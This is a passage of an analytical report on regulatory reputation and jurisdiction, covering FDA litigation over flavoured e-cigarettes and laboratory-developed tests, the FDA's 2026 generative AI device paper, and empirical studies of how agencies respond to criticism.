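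From August 2016, nobody could lawfully start selling a new e-cigarette without the FDA's authorization. For products already on the market, the agency used enforcement discretion, meaning that it chose not to apply a rule it could have applied. It eventually set a deadline of September 2020 for applications. According to the appeals opinion in *Vertigo Vapor, L.L.C. v. FDA* (Law.co, 2026), vaping by young people peaked in 2019, the FDA prioritized action against cartridges in flavours such as fruit and candy in 2020, and many young users then switched to disposable vapes in the same flavours.

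FDA reviewers came to expect makers of flavoured vapes to show that their products helped adult smokers more than tobacco-flavoured ones did, with evidence from a randomized trial, a study that followed users over time, or something equally reliable. Few companies had this evidence. The FDA refused more than 1.2 million flavoured products, according to *Fifth Circuit Vacates FDA PMTA Denials, Reinforces APA Limits on Informal Adjudication*, a Continuum of Risk post by lawyers for some of the companies. By July 2025 the agency had authorized a few dozen e-cigarettes, most of them tobacco-flavoured. It authorized the first fruit-flavoured vapes only in May 2026.

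The companies complained that the FDA had earlier suggested they would probably not need long studies. In January 2024 the full Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, agreed with two of them by 10 votes to 6. Vaping360's *Fifth Circuit Court Rips FDA, Grants Triton Appeal* quotes the judges as saying the FDA had sent manufacturers "on a wild goose chase".

The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* in April 2025. It held that the agency had not unlawfully changed its position on the evidence companies had to provide. But it sent the case back for the lower court to reconsider the FDA's refusal to look at the companies' plans for keeping their products away from children. The FDA put those applications back under review that July, according to Vaping360's *New MDO Appeal Challenges Undeclared FDA Flavor Ban*.

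The justices also declined to decide whether the FDA should have published its standard as a proposed rule and taken comments before applying it. On August 19, 2026, a three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit ruled in *NicQuid v. FDA* that it should have. The panel reasoned that reviewers were applying a binding requirement to every applicant while presenting each refusal as an individual decision. It cancelled the refusals in seven cases and told the FDA to rethink the standard, adopt it properly or find another lawful approach. The agency's earlier attempt to regulate tobacco, in 1996, had drawn a record number of comments but failed because the FDA then lacked the authority.

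The ruling did not declare the standard itself unreasonable or allow anyone to sell the refused products. It conflicts with other courts' decisions, and Tobacco Law Blog's *Fifth Circuit Finds FDA's Flavored ENDS PMTA Standard Requires Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2026) expects a further appeal. Nine days before the ruling, Judge Huie's opinion in *Drip More LLC v. U.S. Food & Drug Administration* (2026) rejected a vape maker's challenge in the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states. The Fifth Circuit itself sided with the FDA earlier in 2026, when another company made a similar argument under the tobacco act instead of the general law on agency procedure.

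The FDA was also losing on other parts of its tobacco work. Dickos (2026) reports in *Barn-Burned* that in June the Fifth Circuit found an FDA fine on a tobacco retailer unconstitutional. In August, Judge Don Willett (2026) faulted the agency for requiring eleven cigarette warnings when Congress had prescribed nine.

Meanwhile, people who wanted stricter rules and companies that wanted faster approvals were both suing the agency. In July 2026 pediatricians, health groups and parents challenged a new policy of letting some e-cigarettes onto the market without the required review, according to Law360's *Parents, Docs Sue FDA Over E-Cig Enforcement Guidance*. In September two subsidiaries of Altria, Philip Morris's parent company, sued the FDA for missing the 180-day deadline for decisions set by the law that Philip Morris had supported. Reason, which favours looser rules, reports that the agency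 announced a review of its approval process the same month. Few people had blamed the FDA for what smokers did before it regulated cigarettes. Once it had accepted responsibility for nicotine, it was blamed both for teenagers' access to vapes and for keeping other vapes from adult smokers.

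## The FDA and laboratory-developed tests

Congress eventually gave the FDA the authority over tobacco that the Supreme Court had denied it. The agency also tried for decades to regulate medical tests that laboratories make for their own use, but has so far failed.

A laboratory-developed test is one that a single laboratory designs, makes and runs itself, instead of buying a kit from a manufacturer. Papagiannopoulos gives the example of tests for the BRCA mutations, which raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a legal analysis of the case that ended the FDA's campaign to regulate these tests.

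### One test, two laws

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 gave the FDA control over medical devices. The agency sorts devices into classes by risk, and the maker of a high-risk device has to show that it is safe and effective before selling it. The legal definition of a device lists instruments, machines, implants, "in vitro reagents" (chemicals that laboratories use on samples outside the body) and similar articles. A boxed test kit is clearly a device, but the definition does not mention tests that a laboratory puts together from its own chemicals and machines. This hardly mattered in 1976, because hospital laboratories mostly ran such tests by hand and in small numbers.

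In 1988 Congress passed a separate law on laboratories, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA). The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs federal health insurance for older and poorer Americans, enforces it. The agency certifies laboratories, sets staff qualifications and arranges regular inspections. Several times a year, laboratories must also analyse samples whose contents the examiners already know.

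A laboratory can satisfy CLIA by showing that its test accurately measures what it is supposed to measure. FDA reviewers would also want evidence that the measurement reliably indicates something about the patient's health, which is called clinical validity. For example, a laboratory might accurately detect a protein in the blood and sell the result as an early sign of cancer. The CLIA rules do not explicitly require the laboratory to show that people with the protein get cancer more often than anyone else.

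### Claims without enforcement

In 1992, the FDA first suggested that these "home-brew" tests were devices, in a draft enforcement guide. Laboratories objected at once, and the agency dropped the draft and assured them that it did not intend to regulate the tests routinely. In 1997 it issued a rule on some of the chemicals laboratories bought for the tests, and mentioned in the introduction that it had authority over the tests as well. It still used enforcement discretion for nearly all of the tests, as it later did for e-cigarettes.

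FDA lawyers later argued that the agency had claimed this authority continuously since 1977, but its officials seem to have had doubts. Citeline's *The Murky Regulatory Arena of Genetic Testing*, a trade report from the early 2000s, describes the FDA as reviewing its jurisdiction over home-brew tests soon after its parent department disbanded an advisory committee on genetic testing.

The FDA needed no extra staff to claim authority over laboratory-developed tests without enforcing it. Laboratories had little reason to sue, and officials could point to their authority if a test hurt someone. But because the agency claimed authority, people could ask why it had done nothing.

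That question became harder to avoid by the 2000s, when some companies were selling complex genetic tests nationwide from one central laboratory. In 2006 the FDA issued a draft policy on tests that use a formula to combine several measurements into one score, such as the chance that a patient's breast cancer will return. It revised the draft in 2007 but never finalized it.

### Maor's model

Maor (2010), in *Organizational reputation and jurisdictional claims*, argues that a regulator is most likely to claim authority over a new technology when its own reputation is at stake. This can happen when the regulator receives new information about how much harm the technology could do. It can also happen when a rival regulator tries to establish formal authority over the technology, or fails to do so when officially required to.

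A rival's advance would worry officials because their agency could lose part of what makes it unique. A rival's failure is also a threat, because if nobody is regulating a dangerous technology, the public may blame whichever agency seems the natural one to do it.

Maor tested the model on four FDA claims of authority and concluded that their histories support it. One concerned gene therapy, which treats disease by altering a patient's genes. In the mid-1980s, a committee at the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, was drafting guidelines for the first experiments. During the same period, the FDA announced that its existing powers over drugs and biological products covered the treatments, and in 1993 it explained the legal basis in detail. No patient had yet died from gene therapy, so the rival committee is the more likely reason for the FDA's claim.

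With human tissue, the FDA acted after evidence of harm had emerged. Surgeons had transplanted bone and skin for decades, and the US Navy had opened the first tissue bank in 1949, according to Javitt's *Human Cellular and Tissue-Based Products (HCT/P), Cell Therapy and Gene Therapy* (2022). In the early 1990s, investigators found that several people had caught HIV from a single donor. The FDA also learned that foreign suppliers were offering tissue from untested donors. In December 1993, it issued a donor-testing rule that took effect immediately.

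The FDA claimed authority over human cloning before anyone had cloned a person. Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, and a few months later an American physicist, Richard Seed, said he would clone people. In January 1998 the FDA declared that nobody could try this without its permission. Javitt and Hudson, in *Regulating (for the Benefit of) Future Persons*, report complaints that the agency had not followed the proper procedure for asserting jurisdiction and was ill suited to judging the ethics of cloning. They thought the agency could still plausibly defend its claim by treating cloning as a kind of gene therapy, so its earlier claim over gene therapy could have supported this one.

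The last case was the FDA's 2006 draft policy on complex diagnostic tests. Advisers had urged the Medicare agency for years to write special CLIA standards for genetic tests. The agency had put the standards on its agenda but decided in 2006 not to go ahead, and the FDA issued its draft the same year. This is probably the best example of a rival agency's failure prompting a claim of authority.

The model is more precise than Carpenter's advice to look at the audience and the threats, because it is based on events that a scholar can date. But in all four of Maor's cases the FDA did claim jurisdiction, so they cannot show how often the same events led to no claim. For example, the Surgeon General's 1964 report contained extremely serious new information about the harm from cigarettes, and the FDA waited three decades to act on it. The model also makes it hard to separate reputation from duty,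 most clearly in the case of infected tissue.

### Theranos, COVID-19 and the 2024 rule

The dispute over laboratory tests continued for fifteen years after Maor published his article in January 2010, so later events are a fair test of his model.

In May 2010 a company announced that a national drugstore chain would sell its genetic testing kits. The FDA objected, the chain pulled out, and in June the agency said it was reconsidering its enforcement discretion for laboratory-developed tests in general. In 2014 it published a draft plan to phase in regulation over nine years.

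The scandal at Theranos, a Californian company, should then have made the FDA's case much stronger. Theranos claimed it could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger, and from 2013 it took samples from customers in drugstores. In October 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company's own machine performed only a small share of the tests and that some employees doubted its accuracy. Theranos later cancelled or corrected tens of thousands of results. In 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors.

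In November 2015, a month after the newspaper's report, the FDA published twenty case studies of laboratory-developed tests that had harmed patients or might have. A year later it gave up on the 2014 plan. The House Appropriations Committee had told the agency to stop work on it and leave the matter to Congress, and Donald Trump had just won the presidency. In January 2017 the FDA released a discussion paper instead of a policy.

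Maor's model covers when an agency makes a claim, but not whether it can hold on to one. Even so, the result is awkward for the model, because the agency retreated when the evidence of harm was more public than ever. The FDA may have retreated partly because few people blamed it for Theranos. FDA inspectors had already objected to the company's blood-collection tube as an unapproved device. The Medicare agency then found that the company's main laboratory put patients in immediate danger, and in 2016 it revoked the laboratory's CLIA certificate. Opponents of the FDA's plan could reasonably say that existing law had worked, though rather late.

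The COVID-19 pandemic damaged the FDA's reputation in the opposite way, by making it look too strict. After the government declared an emergency in February 2020, laboratories needed the FDA's authorization to use their own coronavirus tests, though they would not have needed it in normal times. The government's test kits were faulty, and for several weeks the country could hardly test anyone. Critics accused the FDA of obstruction, and on February 29 it let qualified laboratories start testing while it considered their applications. That summer, the chief lawyer of the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, questioned in a memo whether the FDA had authority over laboratory-developed tests at all. The department then announced that the FDA could not require approval of them without a formal rule.

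But the pandemic also gave the agency better evidence than it had ever had, because laboratories for once had to show it their data. Officials reported that 82 of the first 125 applications had problems with the test's design or with the studies meant to show that it worked. Laboratories had developed these tests in a hurry, so the usual rate of problems may well be lower.

The Biden administration withdrew the department's policy in 2021, and for a time Congress looked likely to settle the question. The VALID Act, introduced in three successive Congresses, would have created a new category for all diagnostic tests and put the FDA in charge of it. In 2022 a Senate committee attached the Act to the bill renewing the FDA's user fees, the same kind of bill that had included the drug safety powers in 2007, but congressional leaders took the Act out. That year the *New York Times* reported that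 positive results from some prenatal tests for rare disorders were usually wrong.

In October 2023 the FDA proposed to regulate the tests by rule. It received more than 6,500 comments, many disputing its authority, according to Foley's *Texas Court Vacates FDA's Laboratory Developed Test (LDT) Final Rule*. The final rule, issued on May 6, 2024, added ten words to the definition of a diagnostic product: "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory". The FDA estimated that the rule would affect 79,114 tests at 1,181 laboratories and cost between $12.6 billion and $79 billion over twenty years. Enforcement would begin in May 2025 and become stricter over several years. The agency still planned to exempt many tests from parts of the rule, including most tests already in use.

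Maor's model only partly explains the 2024 rule. New evidence of harm preceded the rule, but rivalry between regulators did not, because the Medicare agency had issued a joint statement with the FDA in January 2024 supporting the plan. If anyone's failure prompted the rule, it was that of Congress, which is not a rival regulator.

The party in the White House better explains the timing since 2010. The FDA pressed its claim to authority over these tests in 2010, 2014 and 2023, under Democratic presidents. It backed down in 2016, after a Republican won the presidential election, and in 2020 and 2025, under a Republican president. Party doesn't explain everything, since the FDA also claimed authority in 1992 and 2006, under Republican presidents. The most likely explanation is that evidence of harm made FDA officials want the authority, and the president's appointees decided whether they could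 ask for it.

### The Texas ruling

Two groups sued: the American Clinical Laboratory Association, whose members include the largest testing companies, and the Association for Molecular Pathology, a professional society. On March 31, 2025, Judge Sean Jordan of the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas struck down the rule nationwide. Arnold & Porter's *LDTs Are Not Devices Under the FDCA* (2025) says this result was widely expected.

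Jordan began with the definition of a device, which lists only physical objects, and concluded that a device must be a physical object. He saw a laboratory-developed test as a service that trained professionals perform for a doctor. The FDA replied that the chemicals and instruments in such a test work together as a "test system", and that this system is a device no matter who assembles it. Jordan thought this reasoning went too far, because it would also imply that a radiologist manufactures a device by using an x-ray machine to examine a patient, or that a surgeon does by using instruments to repair a heart valve.

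Jordan then reasoned that if the 1976 law had already covered laboratory tests, Congress would have had little reason to pass CLIA, another law about them, in 1988. The FDA answered that the two laws serve different purposes, because CLIA covers how well a laboratory performs a test, while device law covers whether the test is well designed. Jordan found no sign that Congress had thought of them that way.

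The judge also considered what the FDA's reading implied about the past. Selling an unapproved device can be a crime, so if the agency was right, tens of thousands of laboratory workers had been breaking the law for decades, protected only by the FDA's decision not to prosecute them. Officials had once avoided a fight by promising not to enforce their claim, and the judge now treated the consequences of that promise as a reason to doubt the claim. The FDA's old statements about cigarettes had hurt its case before the Supreme Court in much the same way.

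The argument about CLIA is strong, but the comparison with surgeons is more doubtful. It suits a hospital pathologist who adapts a test for one patient, but a company that runs an identical test on hundreds of thousands of samples from across the country looks much more like a manufacturer. Papagiannopoulos notes that Jordan defined these tests as the work of a single laboratory and did not explain what would follow if more than one organization had developed a test.

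When the FDA finished its rule, courts still deferred to agencies as they had at the time of the tobacco case, under a doctrine named after the 1984 Chevron decision. About seven weeks later, in June 2024, the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now use their own judgement to find the best reading of a statute.

Papagiannopoulos thinks the FDA might have won under *Chevron*, and with a different judge perhaps it would have. But *Chevron* helped agencies only when a statute was unclear, and Jordan thought this one was clear enough that he did not need to consider whether so large a question required explicit permission from Congress. *Loper Bright* probably matters more for future claims of authority than for this case. In Carpenter's history of the FDA, judges' trust in the agency was one of the main ways its reputation became legal power,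 and judges now have less room to rely on that trust when deciding how far the agency's authority extends.

The government did not appeal. On September 19, 2025, the FDA formally removed the ten words, in a notice signed by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Gonzalez (2025), in *FDA Formally Rescinds the LDT Final Rule Following Defeat in Court*, called this largely a formality and suspected that the agency wanted credit for deregulation. The notice, FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025), does count the removal as a deregulatory action under an order requiring agencies to remove ten rules for each new one. The FDA also estimates that losing the rule would save about $1.4 billion a year and forgo benefits worth about $3.7 billion. These are mostly the costs and benefits it had published in support of the rule, with the costs now counted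 as savings and the benefits as losses. The estimates are uncertain enough that the savings could exceed the lost benefits.

CLP's *FDA Withdraws Final Rule Regulating Lab Developed Tests* (2025) describes the outcome as a return to enforcement discretion. It looks that way to laboratories, but an agency has discretion only over rules it has the power to enforce, and Jordan held that the FDA had no such power. His ruling does not bind other courts, but Papagiannopoulos thinks its reasoning leaves the agency almost no way to try again without a new statute.

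### The Medicare agency's turn

With the FDA no longer set to regulate these tests, the Medicare agency has begun to consider whether its own rules, the CLIA regulations, are adequate. They have changed little since they took effect in 1992. On July 16, 2026, the agency and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked the public how to update them. The questions covered how laboratories check the tests they develop and whether those checks should include clinical validity. According to Epstein Becker Green's *CMS Seeks Broad Stakeholder Input on CLIA Regulations* (2026), the request itself changed nothing, and any new rules would probably take one to three years.

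The Association for Molecular Pathology (2026), one of the plaintiffs that had defeated the FDA, then asked for more regulation. It urged the Medicare agency to require laboratories to establish the clinical validity of every test they develop. The lack of such a requirement was the gap in regulation that the FDA had wanted to fill. The association also wanted CLIA to be the only federal law on these tests. Its proposed standard would be much easier to meet than an FDA review, because laboratories could use published literature, clinical guidelines and case histories as evidence, as well as trials. Still, the proposal suggests that at least some laboratories had objected to the FDA and its methods more than to proving that their tests are clinically valid.

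### Is generative AI the next claim?

Generative AI, which produces new text or images, looks like the sort of technology Maor had in mind. There is evidence of possible harm. MedTech Dive reports that experts warned an FDA advisory committee in 2025 about people turning to unregulated chatbots for mental health support, and that some chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. Another regulator is interested, since the Medicare agency asked in its July 2026 request how laboratories use AI to interpret results.

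On August 18, 2026, the FDA released a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The agency suggests judging such a device by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of an error would be. A program that offers general information would face less scrutiny than one that changes a patient's treatment by itself. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz 2026) compares the proposed testing to a doctor's career, with examinations, supervised practice and periodic reassessment. Companies that make the underlying AI models could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about them, but the agency would evaluate only the finished device.

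FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the web page that introduces the paper, says the paper does not address whether the agency has the legal authority to implement these ideas or would need more. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper also leaves open which uses of generative AI would count as devices. The FDA still does not oversee ordinary commercial chatbots, although some patient advocates want it to.

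AI devices in general are not new to the FDA either. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* dates the first authorization to 1995. By September 2026 the FDA had authorized more than 1,500, none of them a generative product.

The FDA comes closer to claiming new authority with chatbots that offer therapy. In a paper on digital mental health, it called "AI therapists" a new kind of medical device. One company that provides therapy through an AI voice agent has joined an FDA pilot programme that lets members sell their products without prior authorization while they collect data on patients. The agency is treating the product as a device but choosing not to apply the usual requirement, as it did for decades with laboratory tests.

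The FDA has been so cautious about the rest probably mainly because of restraints that Maor's model leaves out. It had lost in court the year before, and its leaders served an administration that wanted AI products to reach patients faster. The Medicare agency is also hardly a rival, since both agencies belong to the same department and answer to the same secretary.

The Texas ruling may also lead to challenges to the FDA's authority over products it already regards as devices. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over AI that can do a doctor's job. If a radiologist who reads an x-ray is providing a service, a company might argue that software reading the same x-ray is too. A serious weakness in this argument is that Congress exempted certain kinds of medical software from the definition of a device in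 2016, which would have been unnecessary if software could never be a device. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) was more modest, supporting the FDA's general approach but asking it not to apply the word "device" to software outside the statutory definition.

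## Statistical studies of how agencies respond to criticism

Statistical studies apply the same measures of criticism and action to every case, including those in which officials did little. This makes it harder for a researcher to explain whatever an agency did by picking out a threat to its reputation that fits. Most of these studies support Carpenter's view that officials pay close attention to what people think of their agency. They offer much less evidence on whether criticism makes an agency seek a larger remit.

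### Enforcement after bad publicity

When the FDA believes that a company has seriously broken the rules, it can send a warning letter. *Inside Warning Letters* (Li and Gibbs, 2025) explains that the letter sets out the agency's concerns, threatens sanctions and usually gives the company 15 working days to reply. The FDA itself has taken much longer, sending letters issued since January 2020 an average of 124 days after an inspection, according to Li's summary of the same analysis.

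Maor and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2013), in *The Effect of Salient Reputational Threats on the Pace of FDA Enforcement*, examined how long two enforcement divisions in the FDA's drug center took to decide on these letters. Nearly all public criticism of the divisions was for enforcing too little. The divisions decided faster when press coverage of the FDA's consumer protection work became more critical and slower when it became more favourable, but only in periods when the press wrote about the agency often.

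Carpenter would expect this, but the criticism and the faster decisions may have had a common cause. A contaminated drug that injures patients produces angry headlines and also gives conscientious officials a good reason to hurry. The worst dangers probably get the most coverage too, so the finding about heavy coverage doesn't rule out a common cause.

A 2010 scandal at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, allows a better test because it had nothing to do with the agency's work. That April, the SEC's inspector general revealed that 33 employees and contractors had regularly viewed pornography on office computers. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Does the SEC Respond to Reputation Shocks?* (2026), James Blann and Roger White describe a comparison, covering 2008 to 2013, between the six regional offices where some of these people worked and the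 other five.

In the quarter when the scandal broke, the six offices opened about 145% more investigations of public companies, or roughly five per office instead of two. They opened more investigations again in the second quarter of 2011, after a judge forced the SEC to name them. Anything that affected the whole SEC, such as new financial laws, would have affected the other five offices too.

The SEC kept its investigations confidential, so the offices can't have been trying to impress the public. But the agency's leaders could see the investigations, and Congress could put pressure on those leaders. Headquarters also opened more investigations of companies in the six offices' regions, which suggests it had lost some confidence in the offices.

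This is the strongest evidence so far that damage to an agency's reputation can itself change what officials do. But the study covers only eleven offices, and each burst of new investigations lasted about one quarter. The offices also completed more serious accounting cases, which usually take years, so they probably hurried cases that were already under way. Blann and White can't say for certain how much of this was extra effort and how much was convenient timing. The scandal also did lasting damage to the six offices, whose staffing fell by about 5.5% after the public learned their names.

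The effect of bad publicity on enforcement can depend on how much an agency is already doing. *Responsive Change* (Maor and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2016) studied how Centrelink, the Australian government's main welfare agency, dealt with benefit fraud. When the agency had been doing less of some type of work than average, negative coverage led to an increase the next year. Coverage made no difference to work already near its average, and work above its average tended to fall. When the agency's overall output was already high, officials were more likely to respond in other ways, such as public relations and consultations.

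*Selective Performance Response*, a conference paper by Sulitzeanu-Kenan on the same agency, used data from 2000 to 2010 and found that negative coverage raised output only after years of heavy coverage, much as at the FDA. But eleven years of data include only about ten annual changes in the tone of coverage. Unusually low figures also tend to rise the next year, and unusually high ones tend to fall, so the result is convincing only if these movements were larger after years of bad press.

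### Pressure to approve drugs

Publicity can also lead a regulator to approve products faster. In *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002), Carpenter treated drug review as a decision about when to stop collecting information. Waiting longer reduces the FDA's risk of approving a harmful drug, but it makes patients and journalists more impatient. Officials should approve the drug once this pressure outweighs the value of anything they could still learn. The pressure is greater when a disease gets a lot of publicity, so drugs for it should win approval sooner.

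Carpenter tested this on 450 drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1977 and 2000. The FDA approved drugs faster when the press covered the disease more and when the richest organization representing its patients had more money. Approval time also varied with the number of such organizations, but it did not consistently rise or fall as the number grew.

Disease severity is an obvious common cause here, because deadly diseases attract journalists and donors and also give reviewers a good reason to hurry. Staffing could also explain faster approvals. Carpenter, Chernew, Smith and other colleagues (2003) studied 843 applications from the same years and found that review times fell by 3.3 months for every 100 extra staff. More staff can explain why reviews became faster over time. It less easily explains why the FDA reviewed one disease's drugs faster than another's in the same year, unless managers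 assigned more reviewers to the diseases with the most publicity.

The 2002 study also measured attention to diseases, not opinions of the FDA, so it shows the effect of pressure from an audience more directly than the effect of a damaged reputation. Still, it and the study of warning letters are good evidence that concern for reputation doesn't always make a regulator stricter.

### What regulators choose to answer

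An agency can also respond to criticism just by talking. *Organizational reputation, the content of public allegations, and regulatory communication* (Gilad, Maor and Ben-Nun Bloom, 2015) estimates how the content of public allegations against Israel's banking regulator changed the odds of each kind of reply between 1996 and 2012. The regulator tended to deny that it was too strict. When critics called it too lenient, it was more likely to admit a problem, but it mostly blamed somebody else. This is a form of blame avoidance, which means acting to escape blame for a bad outcome whether or not the act reduces the harm.

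An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Organizational Reputation, Regulatory Talk, and Strategic Silence* (Maor, Gilad and Ben-Nun Bloom, 2013), used the regulator's responses from 1998 to mid-2009 to study when it replied at all. The regulator usually stayed silent on subjects where its reputation was strong, and responded on core parts of its work where its reputation was weaker or still forming. *Taking Stock*, Maor's review of research on how regulators communicate, reports a similar pattern at the US Federal Reserve.

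The Israeli regulator also tended to keep quiet about matters outside its jurisdiction, and this finding bears most directly on remits. An agency that wanted to expand could have treated complaints about neighbouring fields as an opportunity. Wilson would expect this silence from an agency that wanted a clear and settled job. The regulator may also have been protecting its reputation, since a regulator that comments on a problem invites people to hold it responsible. But silence is hard to interpret because, as Maor notes, politicians sometimes press agencies to say nothing.

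### Two assessments of one chemical

Reputation might also influence an agency's scientific conclusions. *Organizational reputation and risk regulation* (Rimkutė, 2018) compared how two agencies assessed bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in food packaging. It was a case study based on documents, 13 interviews and a public meeting, with no statistical test.

In 2011 the French food safety agency, ANSES, concluded that exposure to the chemical BPA during pregnancy could endanger the fetus under certain conditions. Campaigners, consumers and the health ministry wanted tougher protection, and France banned BPA from food packaging from 2015. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded in January 2015 that BPA posed no health risk at current levels of exposure. EFSA faced conflicting demands from campaigners, industry and national governments, but none was strong enough to force a particular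 conclusion.

Rimkutė argues that each agency defended the most threatened part of its reputation. ANSES acted as a protector of the public, and asked whether BPA could cause harm but did not estimate how likely that was. EFSA, whose scientific competence and independence were under attack, spent nearly three years weighing the quality of the available studies and measuring the uncertainties.

This explains the style of EFSA's work better than its conclusion. In 2006 and 2010, before ANSES published its warning, EFSA had already found BPA safe at current exposure levels. EFSA also finished its later assessment more than three years after ANSES, so it could use newer research. Rimkutė acknowledges that she did not test other explanations, such as how well each agency was protected from politicians.

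### Do courts favour agencies they admire?

Judges' opinions of an agency matter a good deal for its remit, because judges decide whether its claims of jurisdiction stand. Justice Stephen Breyer said in 2014 that the Supreme Court had confidence in some agencies and not in others, but declined to name them. In *Ruling by Repute*, Guo (2019) tried to measure such differences in confidence in the lower federal courts.

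Guo collected 258 decisions on challenges to the FDA and a random sample of 402 on challenges to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), all from 1972 to 2014. She scored the tone of each opinion from 1, for open criticism of the agency, to 3, for open praise. The FDA averaged 2.23 and won 74% of its cases, while the EPA averaged 1.96 and won 55%. Judges naturally write more kindly about an agency when they rule for it, so Guo also compared only the cases the agencies won. The FDA still scored higher, by 2.36 to 2.15. In the cases the agencies lost, the overall difference was too small to be statistically reliable.

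Guo next tested whether the tone of past opinions predicted later victories. In her fullest model, a score one point higher over the previous eight years was associated with a success rate 56 percentage points higher over the next four. A full point is half the scale, and the gap between the two agencies was 0.27, which would correspond to about 15 percentage points. Tone over the previous four years alone predicted success less reliably, which suggests that an agency's reputation with judges changes slowly.

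These estimates are fragile. The main one is based on 24 data points, each an average of three to 21 cases, and the usual margin of error is unreliable with only two agencies. The model also implies that, for a given tone, an agency that had won more often in the past would win less often in the future. This is hard to explain and may mean that the model is too complicated for so little data. Guo warns that judges may have become less respectful of all agencies over the period, which would have lowered both the judges' tone and the agencies' success rate.

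She also did not separate disputes about an agency's remit from other questions of law, though one of the opinions she quotes concerns remit. In 2010 a federal judge rejected the FDA's attempt to regulate e-cigarettes as drugs or devices and complained of its "tenacious drive to maximize its regulatory power". An agency that claims a wider remit may therefore damage its standing with the judges who will hear its next case.

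### How to measure a reputation

Most of these researchers used the tone of press coverage to measure what people believed about an agency. This was convenient because newspapers cover long periods and researchers can score their articles as positive or negative. But the press is only one of an agency's audiences. After Vioxx, for example, the FDA's standing fell much further with the public than with the senators who wrote the new law, and a single score would not have shown this difference.

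Journalists also have their own reasons for choosing stories, and some scholars argue that these distort the picture an agency is trying to present. Maor replies that agencies still adjust their messages to the subject and the accusation. His reply is persuasive about how agencies behave, but it does not show that press tone accurately measures what legislators, judges or patients think.

Other measures have different weaknesses. Guo's scores come from an audience with power over agencies, but they depend on one person's reading of each opinion. Rimkutė's 2022 review describes newer surveys about several sides of an agency's reputation, and computer programs trained to recognize those sides in text. The surveys are closest to Carpenter's definition, but researchers cannot use them to measure the FDA's reputation in 1985.

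Automated scoring does make it easier to study many agencies at once. Maor, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Balmas (2023), in *The reputational dividends of collaborating with a highly reputable agency*, used it to score press coverage of 30 American agencies from 1980 to 2013. Agencies that signed more cooperation agreements with the FDA later received moderately better coverage. The benefit lasted two years after the cooperation ended and had disappeared after four. The researchers found no sign that better coverage led to more agreements, which helps establish that the agreements came first. However, the study concerns how an agency gains a reputation rather than how it responds to losing one.

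Most studies of how agencies respond to criticism cover a single agency, and the FDA appears repeatedly. Maor lists research applying the theory to agencies in about a dozen countries and the European Union. But scholars choose agencies with interesting reputations and plenty of press coverage. Officials at an obscure agency may care much less about what newspapers write, so the existing results could easily exaggerate how much reputation matters to a typical regulator.

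### The missing evidence on remits

The studies in this section measure the speed of letters and approvals, the number of investigations, the amount of work done, replies to critics and success rates in court. None measures whether an agency sought or gained authority over something it had not regulated before. In nearly all of them, officials were using powers they already had.

The wider literature has much the same gap. In *Taking Stock*, Maor lists eleven kinds of agency behaviour that researchers have linked to reputation, and only one concerns jurisdiction. For that one he cites only his own 2010 study of four FDA claims, which included no case where the agency stayed out. Blann and White's 2026 study makes it more plausible that reputation changes agencies' behaviour, but it does not fill this gap.

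The findings on how agencies use their existing powers are a poor guide to whether they try to expand their remits. An SEC office can open three more investigations without asking Congress, and can return to its usual number the next quarter. Claiming new jurisdiction can bring years of litigation and new blame, so officials who respond to criticism quickly and in small ways might reasonably avoid it. To test this properly, researchers could list the new products that appeared near the edges of many agencies' remits, including those no agency tried to regulate, and check whether agencies under criticism claimed more of them than other agencies did.

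### Reputation and democratic control

If reputation does give agencies power, that power may be hard for voters to control. Bertelli and Busuioc (2020), in *Reputation‐Sourced Authority and the Prospect of Unchecked Bureaucratic Power*, argue that reputation weakens elected politicians' control at two stages. When legislators give an agency a new task, they can attach conditions and procedures, but a respected agency can use its supporters to bargain for more discretion. Later, legislators can monitor the agency's work, but they have less reason to do so if the agency is admired, because challenging it hurts them politically.

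The agency's supporters may be professional bodies, companies or journalists, whom nobody elected. They may also believe the agency has expertise that it lacks. Voters who dislike a policy can then find that their representatives had little influence over it, and that voting them out does not change it.

The best reply is that officials with strong reputations often make better policy. On this view, elected politicians sometimes push agencies towards bad decisions, while officials with some independence can learn from experience and protect what works. Postal officials, for example, refused to use their enforcement powers against President Roosevelt's opponents. Bertelli and Busuioc accept that reputation has produced benefits, but they argue that officials may choose the means while voters and their representatives should set the priorities, and that any sacrifice of democratic control should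 be deliberate.

The reply works best when nearly everyone agrees on the goal, such as delivering the mail or keeping poison out of medicine, and less well when people disagree about whose needs come first. Carpenter's finding that drugs came sooner for diseases with richer patient organizations counts against it, because people with neglected diseases are voters too. But Bertelli and Busuioc may exaggerate how well a reputation keeps politicians away. In 2016, the FDA's reputation did not stop a House committee from telling it to abandon its plan for laboratory tests. The SEC offices that opened more investigations after the 2010 scandal were probably responding to their own leaders and to Congress, the overseers whose influence Bertelli and Busuioc want to preserve.

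## Financial regulators after the 2008 crisis

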